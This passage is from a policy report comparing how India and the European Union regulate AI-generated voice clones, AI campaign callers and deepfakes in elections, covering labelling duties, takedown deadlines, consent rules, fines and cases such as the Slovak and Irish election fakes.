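| | 6 May 2024 | 16 January 2025 | 24 October 2025 |
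|---|---|---|---|
| Label | None | "AI-Generated", "Digitally Enhanced" or "Synthetic Content" | The same words, over at least 10% of the picture (at the top of the screen for video) or the first 10% of audio |
| Maker's name | Not required | Not required | In the metadata or caption |
| Imitating someone | No deepfakes that break existing rules | No new rule | No unlawful content that misleadingly imitates a person without consent |
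| Removal | Within three hours of notice | No new rule | Within three hours, from official party accounts |
| Records | None | None | Creator and time of creation, for the ECI to inspect |

Business Today's *ECI mandates clear labelling of AI-generated content in political campaigns* (2025) sets out the October terms, which apply to every election "until further orders". NewsDrum's *Take down AI content spreading misinformation within 3 hours of report* also covers records.

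According to the wording in the Deccan Herald, the consent rule covers only content that is unlawful and misrepresents someone's identity, appearance or voice without consent "in a manner reasonably likely to mislead or deceive the electorate". An obvious parody such as the "Thief" video would probably be allowed if Congress labelled it. The advisory doesn't specify who can consent on behalf of someone who has died. Karunanidhi's party, which his son led at the time, would presumably have claimed that right.

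### Three seconds of a 30-second call

A candidate in Bihar who speaks no Bhojpuri might let her campaign clone her voice for a 30-second recorded call in that language. The label must take up the first 10 percent of the call, so the first three seconds would have to carry a statement such as "This is an AI-generated message", with the cloned voice starting after that. The EU's code of practice also calls for a spoken disclaimer at the start.

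The percentage works less well at other lengths. A ten-second clip leaves one second for the label, barely enough for the words "synthetic content". The advisory is also open to two readings. If the label has to fill the first tenth, as the comparison with screen area suggests, a three-minute speech must begin with 18 seconds of disclaimer. If it only has to fall somewhere within the first tenth, a campaign could play 15 seconds of the cloned voice before the label.

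A conversational AI call lasts as long as the voter keeps talking, so nobody can calculate a tenth of its length in advance. A sensible campaign would put the label in the first sentence, but the rule as written doesn't require this.

A bigger gap concerns the maker's name, which the advisory lets a campaign give in metadata or a caption. A phone call has neither, so the Bhojpuri call could meet the labelling rule without saying who was behind it. By contrast, US rules for recorded calls to landlines require the caller to say who is responsible but not to mention AI. Another problem is that the three prescribed label phrases are in English, and a voter who gets the call in Bhojpuri may need the warning in Bhojpuri too.

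Campaigns have a commercial reason to leave the label out. Leadtech told Rizwan and Srivastava that 50 to 60 percent of people either don't answer its survey calls or hang up once they realise that the caller isn't human. The figure combines people who never answered with people who hung up, so it doesn't show how many calls a label would end. But a party paying for millions of calls is likely to assume that a label would end many of them.

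### What the rules rest on

Article 324 of the Constitution gives the ECI the superintendence, direction and control of elections. Courts have read it as a power to act where Parliament has made no law, and the ECI relied on it for the October advisory. This power lets the ECI write a new rule within days during a campaign, but the rule does not include an offence and a punishment, as a statute normally would. The ECI also relies on the Model Code of Conduct, a set of campaign rules that has no statutory force and applies from the day the ECI announces an election.

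The stronger penalties come from older laws written for other purposes. Under the Representation of the People Act, 1951, false statements about a candidate's personal character can be a "corrupt practice", and a court can overturn an election result because of one. This covers a defamatory voice clone quite well, but the court hears the case after the election. Police can also use the general criminal law on forgery and impersonation.

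In February 2026, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology introduced binding rules on synthetic media by amending the Information Technology Rules, which govern online platforms. The amendments cover audio, images and video that software has created or altered so that they look or sound authentic, but not routine editing. Users of large platforms must declare synthetic uploads, and the platforms must check the declarations with technical tools. Synthetic audio must begin with a spoken notice. A platform that ignores the rules can lose its "safe harbour", the legal protection from liability for what its users post, according to *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (Singh, 2026).

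The ministry's draft had proposed a 10 percent label, like the ECI's. The final, legally binding rules require only a "prominent" one. Singh explains that this leaves room for technical and creative differences. The 10 percent standard therefore remains only in the ECI's advisory, which carries no penalty.

The amendments also cut the time a platform has to remove unlawful material after a court order or an authorised government notice from 36 hours to three. Platforms must deal with complaints about impersonation or nudity within two hours, down from 24, according to a junior minister's statement to parliament in August, reported in Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). A candidate whose voice someone has cloned would therefore do better to complain of impersonation than to wait for an official notice. India can press platforms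 to meet these deadlines because its safe harbour, unlike the American protection in Section 230, depends on following the rules.

Platforms have objected to the speed. The lawyer Akash Karmakar told Reuters that three hours is "practically impossible" because it leaves no time to consider whether a post is unlawful. Platforms will therefore tend to delete posts before assessing them, and are likely to remove satire and honest criticism along with the fakes.

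The deadline also covers only the last stage of a complaint, after the platform has been notified. According to the Election Commission of India's *Social Media & Fakes News* (2024), a set of training slides for officials, a district committee reported the post to the state's chief electoral officer, whose office passed it to the ECI in Delhi, which contacted the platform. The officials had to state which rule the post broke and supply an English translation of any clip in a regional language. By 2026 state officers with powers under the IT Act were acting on posts themselves, which should have saved at least one step.

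### Approval before the call goes out

The most useful Indian rule for phone calls is an old one about advertising. Before the 2026 state elections, the ECI ordered parties, candidates, other organisations and private individuals to get political adverts approved by a Media Certification and Monitoring Committee before publishing them. The order covers television, radio, social media, "bulk SMS" and "voice messages", according to News On AIR's *EC mandates pre certification of political ads on electronic and digital media* (2026).

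Deccan Chronicle's *Conditions For AI Generated Content For Polls* reported that in Tamil Nadu, recognised parties and their candidates had to apply at least three days ahead and everyone else at least seven days ahead, and that the committees promised decisions within 48 hours. Applicants could appeal to a state committee and then to the ECI.

Pre-certification partly serves the same purpose as voter consent under the American TCPA. An official who finds an uncertified bulk call doesn't have to prove that the voice was fake or that the caller meant to deceive anyone. But the government reads political messages before voters hear them, which American courts would almost certainly not allow. Pre-certification also slows down honest campaigns. If voters get calls in a candidate's cloned voice two days before the election, the candidate can't lawfully send a bulk call to correct them, because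 the application alone takes three days.

She could correct it online, since the training slides don't class messages, photos and videos uploaded to social media accounts as political advertisements, even when a party or candidate uploads them. A party therefore needs approval for a paid advert with a cloned voice, but not for posting the same clip on its own page.

The committee also cannot fully vet a conversational AI caller, because there is no script to approve. It could examine the software's instructions and a few sample calls, but it would not know what the software would later tell a particular voter.

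The telecoms regulator's rules on bulk calls are less helpful because they cover commercial communication, which companies must register to send and customers can block. A call asking for a vote isn't selling anything, so the rules fit it badly. India seems to have no equivalent of the American requirement that voters consent before receiving artificial-voice calls on their mobile phones, which helps explain how a market of 50 million calls could grow so quickly.

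### Accounts that no party owns

The October advisory tells parties to remove misleading content from "official party handles", but much of the hostile material appears elsewhere. The Quint's *AI Videos Spread Unchecked During State Elections, Defying Labelling Rules* (2026) found AI clips attacking the Congress politician Gaurav Gogoi on Instagram accounts called assam.stories and just.assam.vibes. Some showed him in a skullcap, to suggest that he favoured Muslims. The advisory doesn't bind people who run such accounts without formal ties to a party. It does apply if a party is secretly paying them, but someone would have to prove the payment.

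The ECI has tried to close the gap through the platforms. In April 2026 it said they had to act within three hours on misleading or unlawful AI content that anyone reported to them, whoever had posted it. The rule covers public posts but has little effect on WhatsApp, where Abhishek's consultancy was sending its Modi videos, because officials can't see a message there unless a recipient passes it on.

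The rules also apply to consultants only indirectly. The party must keep the records and apply the label, but the consultant makes the clip, often with foreign software. Rajyatantra, another firm working in Bihar, told Rizwan and Srivastava that it already kept audit trails of its AI material and wanted mandatory labels. A firm like that could quickly answer an ECI request for records. A party whose volunteers make videos with free tools would find it much harder. The BJP, Modi's party, was training its Bihar workers to make videos this way.

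This weakness could matter again in 2027, when seven states vote. In *Deepfake threat looms over 2027 assembly polls; agencies flag UP, Punjab, Manipur*, an Intelligence Bureau official told Nanjappa (2026) that people trying to cause trouble would favour AI videos of top politicians. The agencies were worried about "anti-national elements", whom an advisory to parties wouldn't reach.

### Removals and police cases

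In Bihar the police did most of the visible enforcement. By 29 October 2025 the state's Economic Offences Unit had registered 21 first information reports (FIRs), which open criminal investigations. Six concerned AI deepfakes, according to Patna Press' *EOU Files FIRs Against BJP, Congress and RJD for Hate Posts* (2025). The unit had also found 17 links to AI videos. Five days later, before voting began on 6 November, officials said that all 17 were blocked, according to Patna Press' *Bihar EOU Takes Strong Action Against Fake AI Videos Ahead of Polls* (2025).

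The two reports describe the wider total differently. According to the October report, platforms removed 184 objectionable posts after police notices, while the November report says the unit had identified 184 posts and accounts and begun to act. Neither mentions a conviction or a fine. The police brought the cases under election law, the IT Act and the Model Code, mostly for stirring up religious and caste hatred. A missing label doesn't seem to have been the reason for any of them.

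The figures for 2026 are much bigger and harder to interpret. Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu, West Bengal and Puducherry held legislative elections that spring. On 19 April the Election Commission of India's *General Elections and bye-elections 2026* (2026) reported that officials had acted on more than 11,000 posts since 15 March, or roughly 300 a day. The total includes breaches of the Model Code, threats to public order and false stories about the voting process, and the action could be a removal, a police case or a published rebuttal. The commission didn't say how many posts involved AI, how many were removed, or how long removal took.

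According to the same press note, the public sent 323,099 complaints through the ECI's C-Vigil app, and officials resolved about 96 percent within 100 minutes. These figures cover every kind of breach, so they don't show how many complaints involved cloned voices or how quickly officials resolved them.

In the best independent check, which was small, a fact-checking team at The Quint searched social media by keyword and found around 19 AI videos about four of the elections, posted between January and April 2026. Neither the posters nor the platforms had labelled any of them. Several were on official accounts of the BJP, Congress and the DMK, including cheerful videos about manifestos that deceived nobody and would have lost little by carrying a label.

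The nineteen videos can't give a compliance rate because the team didn't choose them at random, and some predate the February amendments or the ECI's announcement of the elections on 15 March. But the big parties were breaking the rule on their own accounts, where a breach is easiest to spot, and there is no public sign that the ECI punished any of them. The ECI could have started with those accounts and published a count of labelled and unlabelled posts. No comparable audit of phone calls exists, so nobody outside the campaigns can say how many cloned-voice calls in 2026 began with a disclaimer.

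### The charge of partisanship

Waghre (2026) argues in *Synthetic Media in Elections and Politics in India* that the ECI has been slow to act against the BJP. His best example is from the eve of voting in Maharashtra in November 2024, when the BJP's official account posted what it said were leaked audio recordings implicating several people, one of them from a rival party, in a scam. Two fact-checking organisations judged that at least three of the clips appeared to be AI-generated. Waghre found no evidence that the ECI had acted, and the posts were still online in January 2026, more than a year after they should have been removed under the three-hour rule.

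The ECI acted faster when it was the target itself. In August 2025 it labelled a Congress video "Misleading" and told the public it was AI-generated, LatestLY (2025) reported. The video had accused the commission of stealing voters' rights. In March 2026 police in Kerala opened a case against X and one of its users over an AI video of Modi and the ECI, according to the OECD's *Kerala Police Investigate AI-Generated Defamatory Video Targeting PM and Election Commission* (2026).

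These examples suggest a pattern but don't prove one. Rebutting a claim about your own conduct is milder than ordering a party to delete something. Kerala's government at the time opposed the BJP, so party loyalty is a poor explanation for the police case there. In Bihar, where the BJP shared power, the police named the BJP alongside Congress and the RJD, the state's main opposition party. Waghre himself notes that in 2024 the ECI reportedly wrote to the presidents of both the BJP and Congress about breaches of the Model Code.

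The complaint about the ECI's silence is harder to answer. When the BJP's Assam branch released AI videos in September 2025 that showed Muslims as illegal immigrants, it was Congress that went to the police, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Video by Assam BJP Sparks Communal Tensions and Legal Action* (2025). The following February, the same branch posted an AI video of the state's chief minister shooting at photographs of men in skullcaps, then deleted it after a public outcry. Waghre's criticism also covers conventional animation, which suggests that any reluctance by the ECI has more to do with the message and the party than with the technology.

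The ECI doesn't appear to have answered the charge directly. The closest it came was in July 2026, when Chief Election Commissioner Gyanesh Kumar told the ECI's media officers that its every action is based on the Constitution and election law, and pointed to high turnout as proof of public trust (*CEC Gyanesh Kumar Urges ECI to Prevent Misinformation*, 2026). Turnout is weak evidence, since people who distrust an election commission may still want to vote. A breakdown of the 11,000 posts by party and outcome would be a far better answer, and the ECI presumably has the data.

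### The four test cases in India

| Test case | Main Indian rules | Where they fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile clone | Consent rule, criminal law, pre-certification of bulk voice messages, removal of online copies | The advisory doesn't bind an anonymous caller, and a platform can't remove a finished call |
| Authorised clone | Lawful with a label in the first 10%, a record of who made it, and certification for a bulk call | The listener may not learn who sent the call |
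| AI volunteer | Calls need the audio label; bulk texts need certification | Nobody can certify a conversation in advance, and the duty to label text is doubtful |
| Invented supporters | Spending rules; ban on impersonation and misinformation | Ordinary posts need no certification, and the 2026 platform rules don't cover text |

Steve Kramer's fake Biden calls would have broken more rules in India than they did in the United States. Sending a bulk voice message without a certificate is a breach whatever its content, and the consent rule would also apply if Kramer, a political consultant, was working for a party at the time. But the Indian rules have no equivalent of the American damages of at least $500 per call, and cloned-voice calls made on the last evening of a campaign would reach voters before any committee met.

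India's rules on voice clones that a candidate has authorised are clearer than Colorado's or Minnesota's. A candidate may use a clone of her voice to speak Bhojpuri, but she must disclose this in the first three seconds of the audio.

The October advisory sets label sizes for images, audio and video. The January advisory, which the ECI has kept in force, also covers "other materials" created by AI, according to Storyboard18's *Election Commission's advisory to political parties* (2025). A campaign's AI-written texts, such as those from the AI volunteer, could therefore need a label, although no one has said how the one-tenth label size would apply to a text message. Signing the texts with a human name breaks no specific rule, unless the name belongs to a real person.

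The most promising Indian rule against invented supporters is the one on campaign spending. Candidates must declare their genuine social media accounts when they file their nominations. They must also report what they spend on online campaigning, including content and the salaries of the people who run the accounts, and parties must file their own statement within 75 days of a state election. A candidate who hired a firm to run 500 fake voter accounts would have to report the payment or hide it, and hiding it would break the spending rules even if every post was true. The ECI would still have to connect the accounts to the firm and the firm to the candidate.

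## Disclosing the voice, the machine and the payer: the European Union

An Italian candidate who speaks no German might let her campaign clone her voice for a 30-second recorded call to German-speaking voters in South Tyrol. India's advisory would require her to label the call, but it sets no specific penalty if she doesn't. In the European Union, a campaign that leaves out the label risks a fine. It must also name the sponsor of the call and, in Italy, get each voter's consent beforehand. These duties come from three laws, and a fourth applies to the largest platforms if the campaign posts the recording online.

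| Law | Who must act | Main duty | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Tell people that a machine is talking; mark and label synthetic content | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Regulation 2024/900 | Sponsors, and firms that make or carry political adverts | Label the advert and name the sponsor | 10 October 2025 | 6% of annual income, budget or turnover |
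| Digital Services Act (DSA) | Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assess and reduce risks to elections | August 2023 for the first platforms | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| ePrivacy Directive | Whoever places the call | Get consent before automated marketing calls | 2003, through national laws | Set by each country |

### Telling voters that they are talking to a machine

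Unlike American telephone law, Article 50(1) of the AI Act gives voters a right to know that the caller is software. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published 13 days before the disclosure duty began, say that the system should make a spoken statement at the start of a call, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". A tone can support the statement but can't replace it. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

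An AI volunteer that opens with "Hi, it's Ashley" would break this rule. The European Commission considers a vague word like "assistant", or a human-like persona, insufficient without a clear statement that the caller is an AI. The software must also disclose what it is when a voter asks or seems confused. AI agents, meaning software that carries out tasks for someone, must disclose whom they are acting for. The opening would therefore have to be closer to "I'm an AI calling for the Rossi campaign."

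Disclosure is not required where it is obvious that the other party is a machine, but campaigns can hardly use this exception. People may know that chatbots exist and still not recognise one. The Commission limits the exception to situations that leave almost no doubt, and rules it out where the general public, including elderly people, may be on the call.

The same duty covers text messages. In American campaigns, a human often sends the first text and an AI takes over when the voter replies. Under EU law, such a campaign would have to disclose the AI when it starts answering. It could avoid this duty by having staff properly review and send each reply, but it isn't enough that a human could step in. Someone who clicks "send" thousands of times an hour, as in the system that Joe Shields complained about to the FCC, is unlikely to be reviewing the messages properly.

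The weakness of Article 50(1) is that it binds the provider, not the deployer. A campaign that has a chatbot built and runs it under its own name is a provider and has the duty itself. If the campaign rents a finished product, the duty falls on the vendor, which must make sure that voters get the notice for as long as the system is in use. But a campaign that tells a rented bot to pass for a human breaks no duty of its own under this paragraph, unless it changes the system enough to become a provider too.

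### Does a cloned voice need a spoken label?

A recorded call can't answer the voter, so Article 50(1) doesn't apply to it. The Italian candidate's call comes under Article 50(4), which requires deployers to disclose deepfakes.

Neither the candidate's consent nor her honesty prevents the call from being a deepfake. Under the guidelines, content can be a deepfake without any intention to deceive, and the Commission's examples include a podcast that clones its regular presenters and a company that makes a realistic avatar of its own chief executive. The Commission exempts AI translations of text from machine-readable marking but expressly requires marking for realistic speech in a specific person's voice, so the argument that the campaign only translated her words would not exempt the call. A voter in Bolzano who heard it would also reasonably believe that the candidate speaks German.

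Summaries of the EU's code of practice differ on whether the label must be spoken. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, says signatories can use audible disclosure "as an additional method". DLA Piper reads the code as requiring a spoken disclaimer at the start of audio-only content.

DLA Piper is right about audio, and Munch's phrase fits the rule for video but not for phone calls. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), signatories must show a visible label on images and video, and a spoken notice is only an extra. Where a visible label isn't possible, they "will" include a short audible disclaimer in plain language at the beginning, and the code defines "will" as marking a mandatory measure.

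Instead of a spoken disclosure, a signatory may use another sound, such as a short jingle, if it also runs a public information campaign or something similar to teach listeners what the sound means. A spoken disclosure would be simpler for a party phoning strangers two weeks before an election.

The code has no rule specifically for phone calls. It requires an additional visual label for audio when a screen is available, and mentions smartphones, but a campaign doesn't control what appears on a voter's phone during an ordinary call. The campaign would have to rely on the spoken disclaimer. This may be in English or the language of the content, so the South Tyrol call could open with an English sentence before continuing in German. But signatories must also consider the audience's language skills, so German is the safer choice. Unlike the Indian advisory, the code sets no minimum length for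 the disclaimer. It calls for reminders during long recordings and after interruptions, which also make a clip from the middle of a speech more likely to include a disclosure.

The code is voluntary, but a campaign that hasn't signed it must still comply with the Act. According to the European Commission's *Strong backing for the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026), 266 organisations had signed by 18 November, 219 of them as deployers. The signatories include advertising agencies such as Dentsu and several McCann offices, but no recognisable political party. Regulators expect non-signatories to explain how they comply, for instance by comparing their own practice with the code.

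### Marks that survive a phone call

Article 50(2) requires providers to put machine-readable marks in synthetic audio, images, video and text so that others can detect that the content is synthetic. Systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. Reed Smith's *Always read the label* attributes the delay to the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act. The delay covered only these marks, so the duties to tell people they are dealing with a machine and to label deepfakes began in August for everyone.

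Audio needs two marks under the code. One is a digitally signed note in the file's metadata, which is useless in a phone call because the voter receives only the sound. The other is a watermark, an inaudible signal within the sound itself. The European Commission wants the watermark to survive compression, changes of pitch, and being played aloud and re-recorded, as far as technically feasible. If the watermark survives, a fact-checker could run a voter's recording of a suspicious call through a detector, which providers must offer free to the police, regulators and journalists.

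A watermark could identify the company whose software made a voice, but not the person who used it. The Commission says marks should show how content was made, and that providers shouldn't process information about its creator for this purpose. In the New Hampshire case, Pindrop worked out from the sound alone that ElevenLabs's software had produced the fake Biden voice. A watermark could identify the company faster and more reliably, but investigators would still need ElevenLabs's customer records. ElevenLabs isn't on the November list of signatories, although Resemble AI is.

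Conversational AI callers may escape the marking rule. The guidelines allow providers to leave marks out of real-time content that nobody records or passes on, if marking isn't technically feasible and the listener knows the content comes from AI. The code also requires no watermark on text shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, which is longer than most campaign texts and social media posts. Signatories don't have to make their watermark detectors work together until 2 February 2027, so until then someone with a suspicious recording may need to try several.

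### Satire, private individuals and old recordings

The EU requires disclosure even for satire, but evidently satirical, artistic or fictional work needs only a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work. On a website, the code lets a satirist put the label beside the video instead of on it, provided viewers notice it without having to click. Christopher Kohls's mock Kamala Harris advert might therefore have needed only an AI icon next to the player, which partly answers the Californian judge's objection that a compulsory disclaimer ruins the joke. The Commission reads "evidently" strictly, so a clip that mixes satire with information needs the ordinary label.

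Private individuals don't have to label deepfakes if they act in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. Under the Commission's May draft, quoted by the blog ravinote (2026), making a deepfake publicly available was not purely personal, so someone who posted a fake of a mayor couldn't have claimed the exemption. The Commission broadened the exemption in the final text, adopted in July, which lists individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media among its examples of exempt use.

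This exemption is probably the biggest gap in Article 50 for elections. An unpaid enthusiast can clone a rival candidate's voice and post the result without a label. The exemption ends if the person regularly earns money from the activity or acts on behalf of a campaign, so a party can't use volunteers to avoid labelling. But a regulator would have to prove the connection, as the ECI would with anonymous accounts in India. The provider still has to mark the audio, and national law on impersonation still applies.

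Two smaller gaps help professionals. A client that commissions an advert without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI isn't a deployer, so the agency has the duty to disclose. And nobody has to label a deepfake made before 2 August 2026, though the Commission encourages people to label older clips that they continue to spread. Article 50 would not have required a campaign to label cloned audio that it made in July and played in September.

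Some countries go further and punish the imitation itself. According to DLA Piper, the French criminal provision mentioned earlier applies to anyone who circulates an AI imitation of a real person that is neither authorised nor recognisable as a fake. In 2025 Italy made it a crime, punishable by one to five years in prison, to spread deceptive deepfakes that cause unjust harm to the person depicted. Neither offence would apply to the candidate who cloned her own voice.

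### Naming who paid

Regulation 2024/900 requires disclosure of who is behind a message, which an AI label doesn't tell voters. This duty began to apply ten months before the AI disclosure duty in Article 50.

The regulation's definition of political advertising covers messages from or for a political actor, and messages from anyone else that are designed and likely to influence a vote or legislation. It applies only to messages normally provided for payment, through in-house work or as part of a campaign. They can be in any medium, including posters and recorded calls. The definition excludes purely private messages and personal opinions.

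Each advert must be clearly labelled as political advertising and must name its sponsor, whoever ultimately controls the sponsor, where relevant, and the election it concerns. It must also disclose whether the advertiser targeted particular groups, and point to a fuller notice that includes the amounts spent and their source. During the last three months before an election, firms generally can't sell political advertising to sponsors from outside the EU.

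The South Tyrol call needs both labels, because the advertising label doesn't have to mention a synthetic voice and the AI label doesn't have to mention money. The wording could perhaps be: "This is an AI-generated voice. Political advertisement paid for by the Rossi campaign for the Senate election." The details of spending can go on a website. Spoken in German, the two labels take up roughly a third of a 30-second call, a significant loss of time for the campaign, but they give the listener information that the Indian label leaves out.

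If someone reports an unlawful advert during the last month before the vote, the publisher generally has 48 hours to deal with the report, compared with three hours in India. The 48-hour limit suits a dispute over a missing sponsor better than a clip that appears two days before polling.

### Whether the campaign may phone at all

The 2002 ePrivacy Directive allows "automated calling and communication systems without human intervention" for direct marketing only with the prior consent of the person called. This wording suits a conversational AI caller better than the American phrase "artificial voice", because it depends on whether a human takes part in the call, not what the voice sounds like. Text messages also need consent. For calls made by live volunteers, each country chooses between requiring consent and letting people opt out.

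The Directive doesn't define direct marketing, and countries disagree on whether asking for a vote is a form of it.

- **Italy:** the data protection authority treats electoral propaganda much like other marketing. Parties need consent for recorded calls, texts and emails.
- **France:** the consent rule in the postal and communications code covers messages that promote goods, services or the image of someone who sells them. A party sells neither, so the statute doesn't clearly reach its calls, although data protection law still restricts how it may use phone numbers.
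- **Spain:** the election law provides that electoral propaganda sent by electronic means doesn't count as commercial communication. The sender must make its electoral nature clear and offer an easy way to object.

The Italian candidate would therefore have to find German speakers who had already agreed to automated calls from her party, and she may not find many. A French candidate phoning Breton speakers with the same software could fairly argue that she didn't need the same consent. The laws on AI voices are identical in both countries, so the 2002 directive, though not written with voice clones in mind, may make the larger practical difference.

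### Slovakia, Ireland and Hungary

Among the newer laws, only the DSA was in force when the best-known European fake appeared. On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, an audio clip circulated in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss buying votes with the journalist Monika Tódová. Both denied that the conversation took place, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation. Slovakia's pre-election silence had begun, which limited what the media could broadcast about the clip. Meta's policy on manipulated media at the time targeted faked video and did not cover the audio.

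Šimečka's party came second, about five points behind Robert Fico's Smer. Nobody has shown that the clip swung the election, though some commentators concluded that it had, and the campaign contained plenty of other misinformation. The case does show that a fake can appear too late for any ordinary procedure to deal with it. The authorities never publicly identified who made the clip.

Article 50 would have been little help. Someone trying to discredit a candidate wouldn't have added a spoken disclaimer, and an individual with no link to a party might not have been required to. The DSA is more useful because it binds the platform. It suggests that very large platforms take measures such as prominently marking content that falsely appears authentic. The European Commission points out that this covers fakes made with any tool, so a platform needn't first establish whether AI was involved.

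Ireland's case went better. Three days before the presidential election of 24 October 2025, a video on Facebook imitated a bulletin from the national broadcaster, RTÉ. It showed a cloned Catherine Connolly, the leading candidate, announcing her withdrawal, and copies of RTÉ's journalists reporting that the vote would not go ahead. Connolly quickly called it a disgraceful attempt to mislead voters. Meta removed the video after about six hours, according to press accounts, but it had already spread widely. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, contacted Meta about its duties under the DSA, and the Electoral Commission also raised the matter with platforms. Connolly won with about 63 percent of the vote.

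Six hours is far better than the Slovak response, though a false claim that there is no election does most of its harm in that time. The account's name, "RTÉ News AI", wouldn't have counted as a label under the present rules, because the code requires a label on the content itself or one that appears to viewers to be on it. Most people who saw a shared copy would hardly have noticed the account's name.

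In Hungary, which voted on 12 April 2026, the source of a disputed fake was known. The previous autumn Balázs Orbán, the prime minister's political director, had shared an AI-made video in which the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, appeared to announce pension cuts. Magyar announced a criminal complaint. During the campaign the Budapest branch of the governing party, Fidesz, also posted an AI video of a little girl waiting for her father, who is executed in a war.

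Article 50 didn't yet apply to either video, but its terms fit both. A senior official campaigning for his party isn't acting in a purely personal capacity, so Orbán would have had to label the first. The second depicted nobody in particular, but under the guidelines a deepfake may show people and events that could plausibly exist. A regulator can fine a publisher that operates openly and has a budget, whereas in the Slovak case it would have had no one to fine.

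### How long the DSA takes

The DSA requires platforms to act on reports of illegal content in a timely way, but it sets no fixed number of hours for removing a fake, and a false statement about a candidate may not be illegal in the country concerned. In its 2024 election guidelines, the European Commission recommended that platforms label deepfakes, keep incident teams ready and stay in touch with national authorities. Platforms that have signed the EU's code on disinformation also run a rapid response system that lets fact-checkers flag urgent material around an election.

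Formal enforcement is far slower. The Commission opened a case against TikTok in December 2024, only 11 days after Romania's constitutional court annulled the country's presidential election. But its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, came nearly two years after it opened the investigation into X. The fine concerned X's blue ticks, its archive of adverts and researchers' access to data, not election fakes. A platform that neglects an election in October is unlikely to be penalised before the winner takes office, and until then the pressure on it comes mostly from phone calls like those in Ireland.

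### Google and Meta stop selling political adverts

Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political adverts in the EU before Regulation 2024/900 took effect. Meta made a similar announcement in July 2025, which also covered adverts on social issues. Google objected that the definition of political advertising was too broad for it to identify such adverts reliably at scale, and that there was no dependable data on local elections across the EU. Meta called the requirements unworkable and complained of legal uncertainty. The regulation also requires advertisers to get a person's explicit consent before using their data to target political adverts online.

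The two biggest sellers of online political advertising had therefore stopped selling it by the day the transparency law began to apply. Critics argue that this favours parties that already have large followings, because newcomers can no longer pay to reach people who don't follow them. They also argue that it pushes campaigning into ordinary posts, which carry no sponsor label and don't appear in an advert archive. Unpaid posts by campaign staff may still count as in-house political advertising under the regulation, but no seller asks for the sponsor's name or records the spending.

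The Netherlands had an early example of AI campaign images that could spread without paid adverts. Shortly before the Dutch election of October 2025, newspapers revealed that two members of parliament from Geert Wilders's party were running an anonymous Facebook page that published AI images of a rival, Frans Timmermans. In Hungary, Fidesz spent 2025 organising its online supporters into groups that could spread its messages without paid promotion.

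The withdrawal does not explain every case. The Slovak and Irish fakes were ordinary posts, and the Slovak one appeared while Meta was still selling political adverts. Hoaxers rarely want to buy adverts, because they would have to give the platform their bank details. The withdrawal matters more for openly sponsored messages, such as the Italian candidate's German-language video, because a paid advert would have had to name her campaign and leave a public record of its cost. Google and Meta could also have chosen to comply, at least for registered parties, so the regulation only partly explains the gap.

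### Who enforces the rules, and what a breach costs

National market surveillance authorities, which check that products comply with EU law, enforce most of Article 50. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to these authorities. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot from a large AI developer. Under the DSA, the Commission supervises the very large platforms together with a coordinator in each country.

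In Italy the National Cybersecurity Agency is the market surveillance authority, the data protection authority enforces consent rules, and the communications regulator, AGCOM, coordinates enforcement of the DSA. A voter who got the South Tyrol call without consent or a label would have reason to complain to the data protection authority about the consent and to the cybersecurity agency about the label. The AI Act powers of these bodies include no election timetable. Sweden voted on 13 September 2026, six weeks after Article 50 took effect, and Latvia on 3 October, but no fine under the article had become public by early December.

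The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. A political consultancy with a turnover of €300,000 would face at most €9,000, however many voters it called. A US court could award about as much, $9,000, to 18 people who each received one call, at the minimum rate of $500 a call. Voters can't collect the European fine, so they have less reason to investigate.

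### The four test cases in the European Union

| Test case | AI Act | Other rules | Where they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile clone | The caller must label the voice unless the use is purely personal; the provider must mark it | National criminal and privacy law; consent for automated calls in some countries | An anonymous caller ignores the label, and small firms face small fines |
| Authorised clone | Lawful with a spoken label | Must name the sponsor; consent depends on the country | An agency, not the campaign, may carry the labelling duty |
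| AI volunteer | The provider must make it disclose that it is a machine and for whom it acts | Sponsor label; consent for calls and texts in some countries | A campaign renting the software has no such duty itself |
| Invented supporters | Realistic profile pictures and videos need a label, as do many political texts | Paid messages must name the sponsor; platforms must reduce election risks | Someone has to discover that the people don't exist |

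Steve Kramer couldn't have relied on the personal-use exemption for his fake Biden calls, because he was a professional consultant working with paid contractors. Under EU rules, investigators could have cited the missing AI label, the undisclosed sponsor and perhaps the lack of consent, whether or not Biden was a candidate. They would still have needed phone records to find Kramer.

The AI volunteer faces stricter rules in the EU than in the United States or India, because Article 50(1) applies equally to text and spoken conversations.

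Article 50 also covers invented supporters, which most laws on cloned voices don't. AI-written text isn't a deepfake under the Act, according to Tech Policy Press' *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice Explained*, but the European Commission counts realistic personas as deepfakes even when they copy no real person. An AI-generated photograph of an invented retired nurse from Lyon therefore needs a label. If the account using the photograph replies to people automatically, the duty to tell them they are dealing with a machine also applies, since the Commission lists social media bots among the systems that duty covers.

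AI-generated text published to inform the public about politics also needs a label, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A firm running 500 false accounts could easily pay someone to check each post, but to use the exception it would also have to publish the name and contact details of whoever is responsible. That would remove much of the secrecy its clients pay for.

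## Banning imitations of candidates near an election: South Korea, Brazil and Singapore

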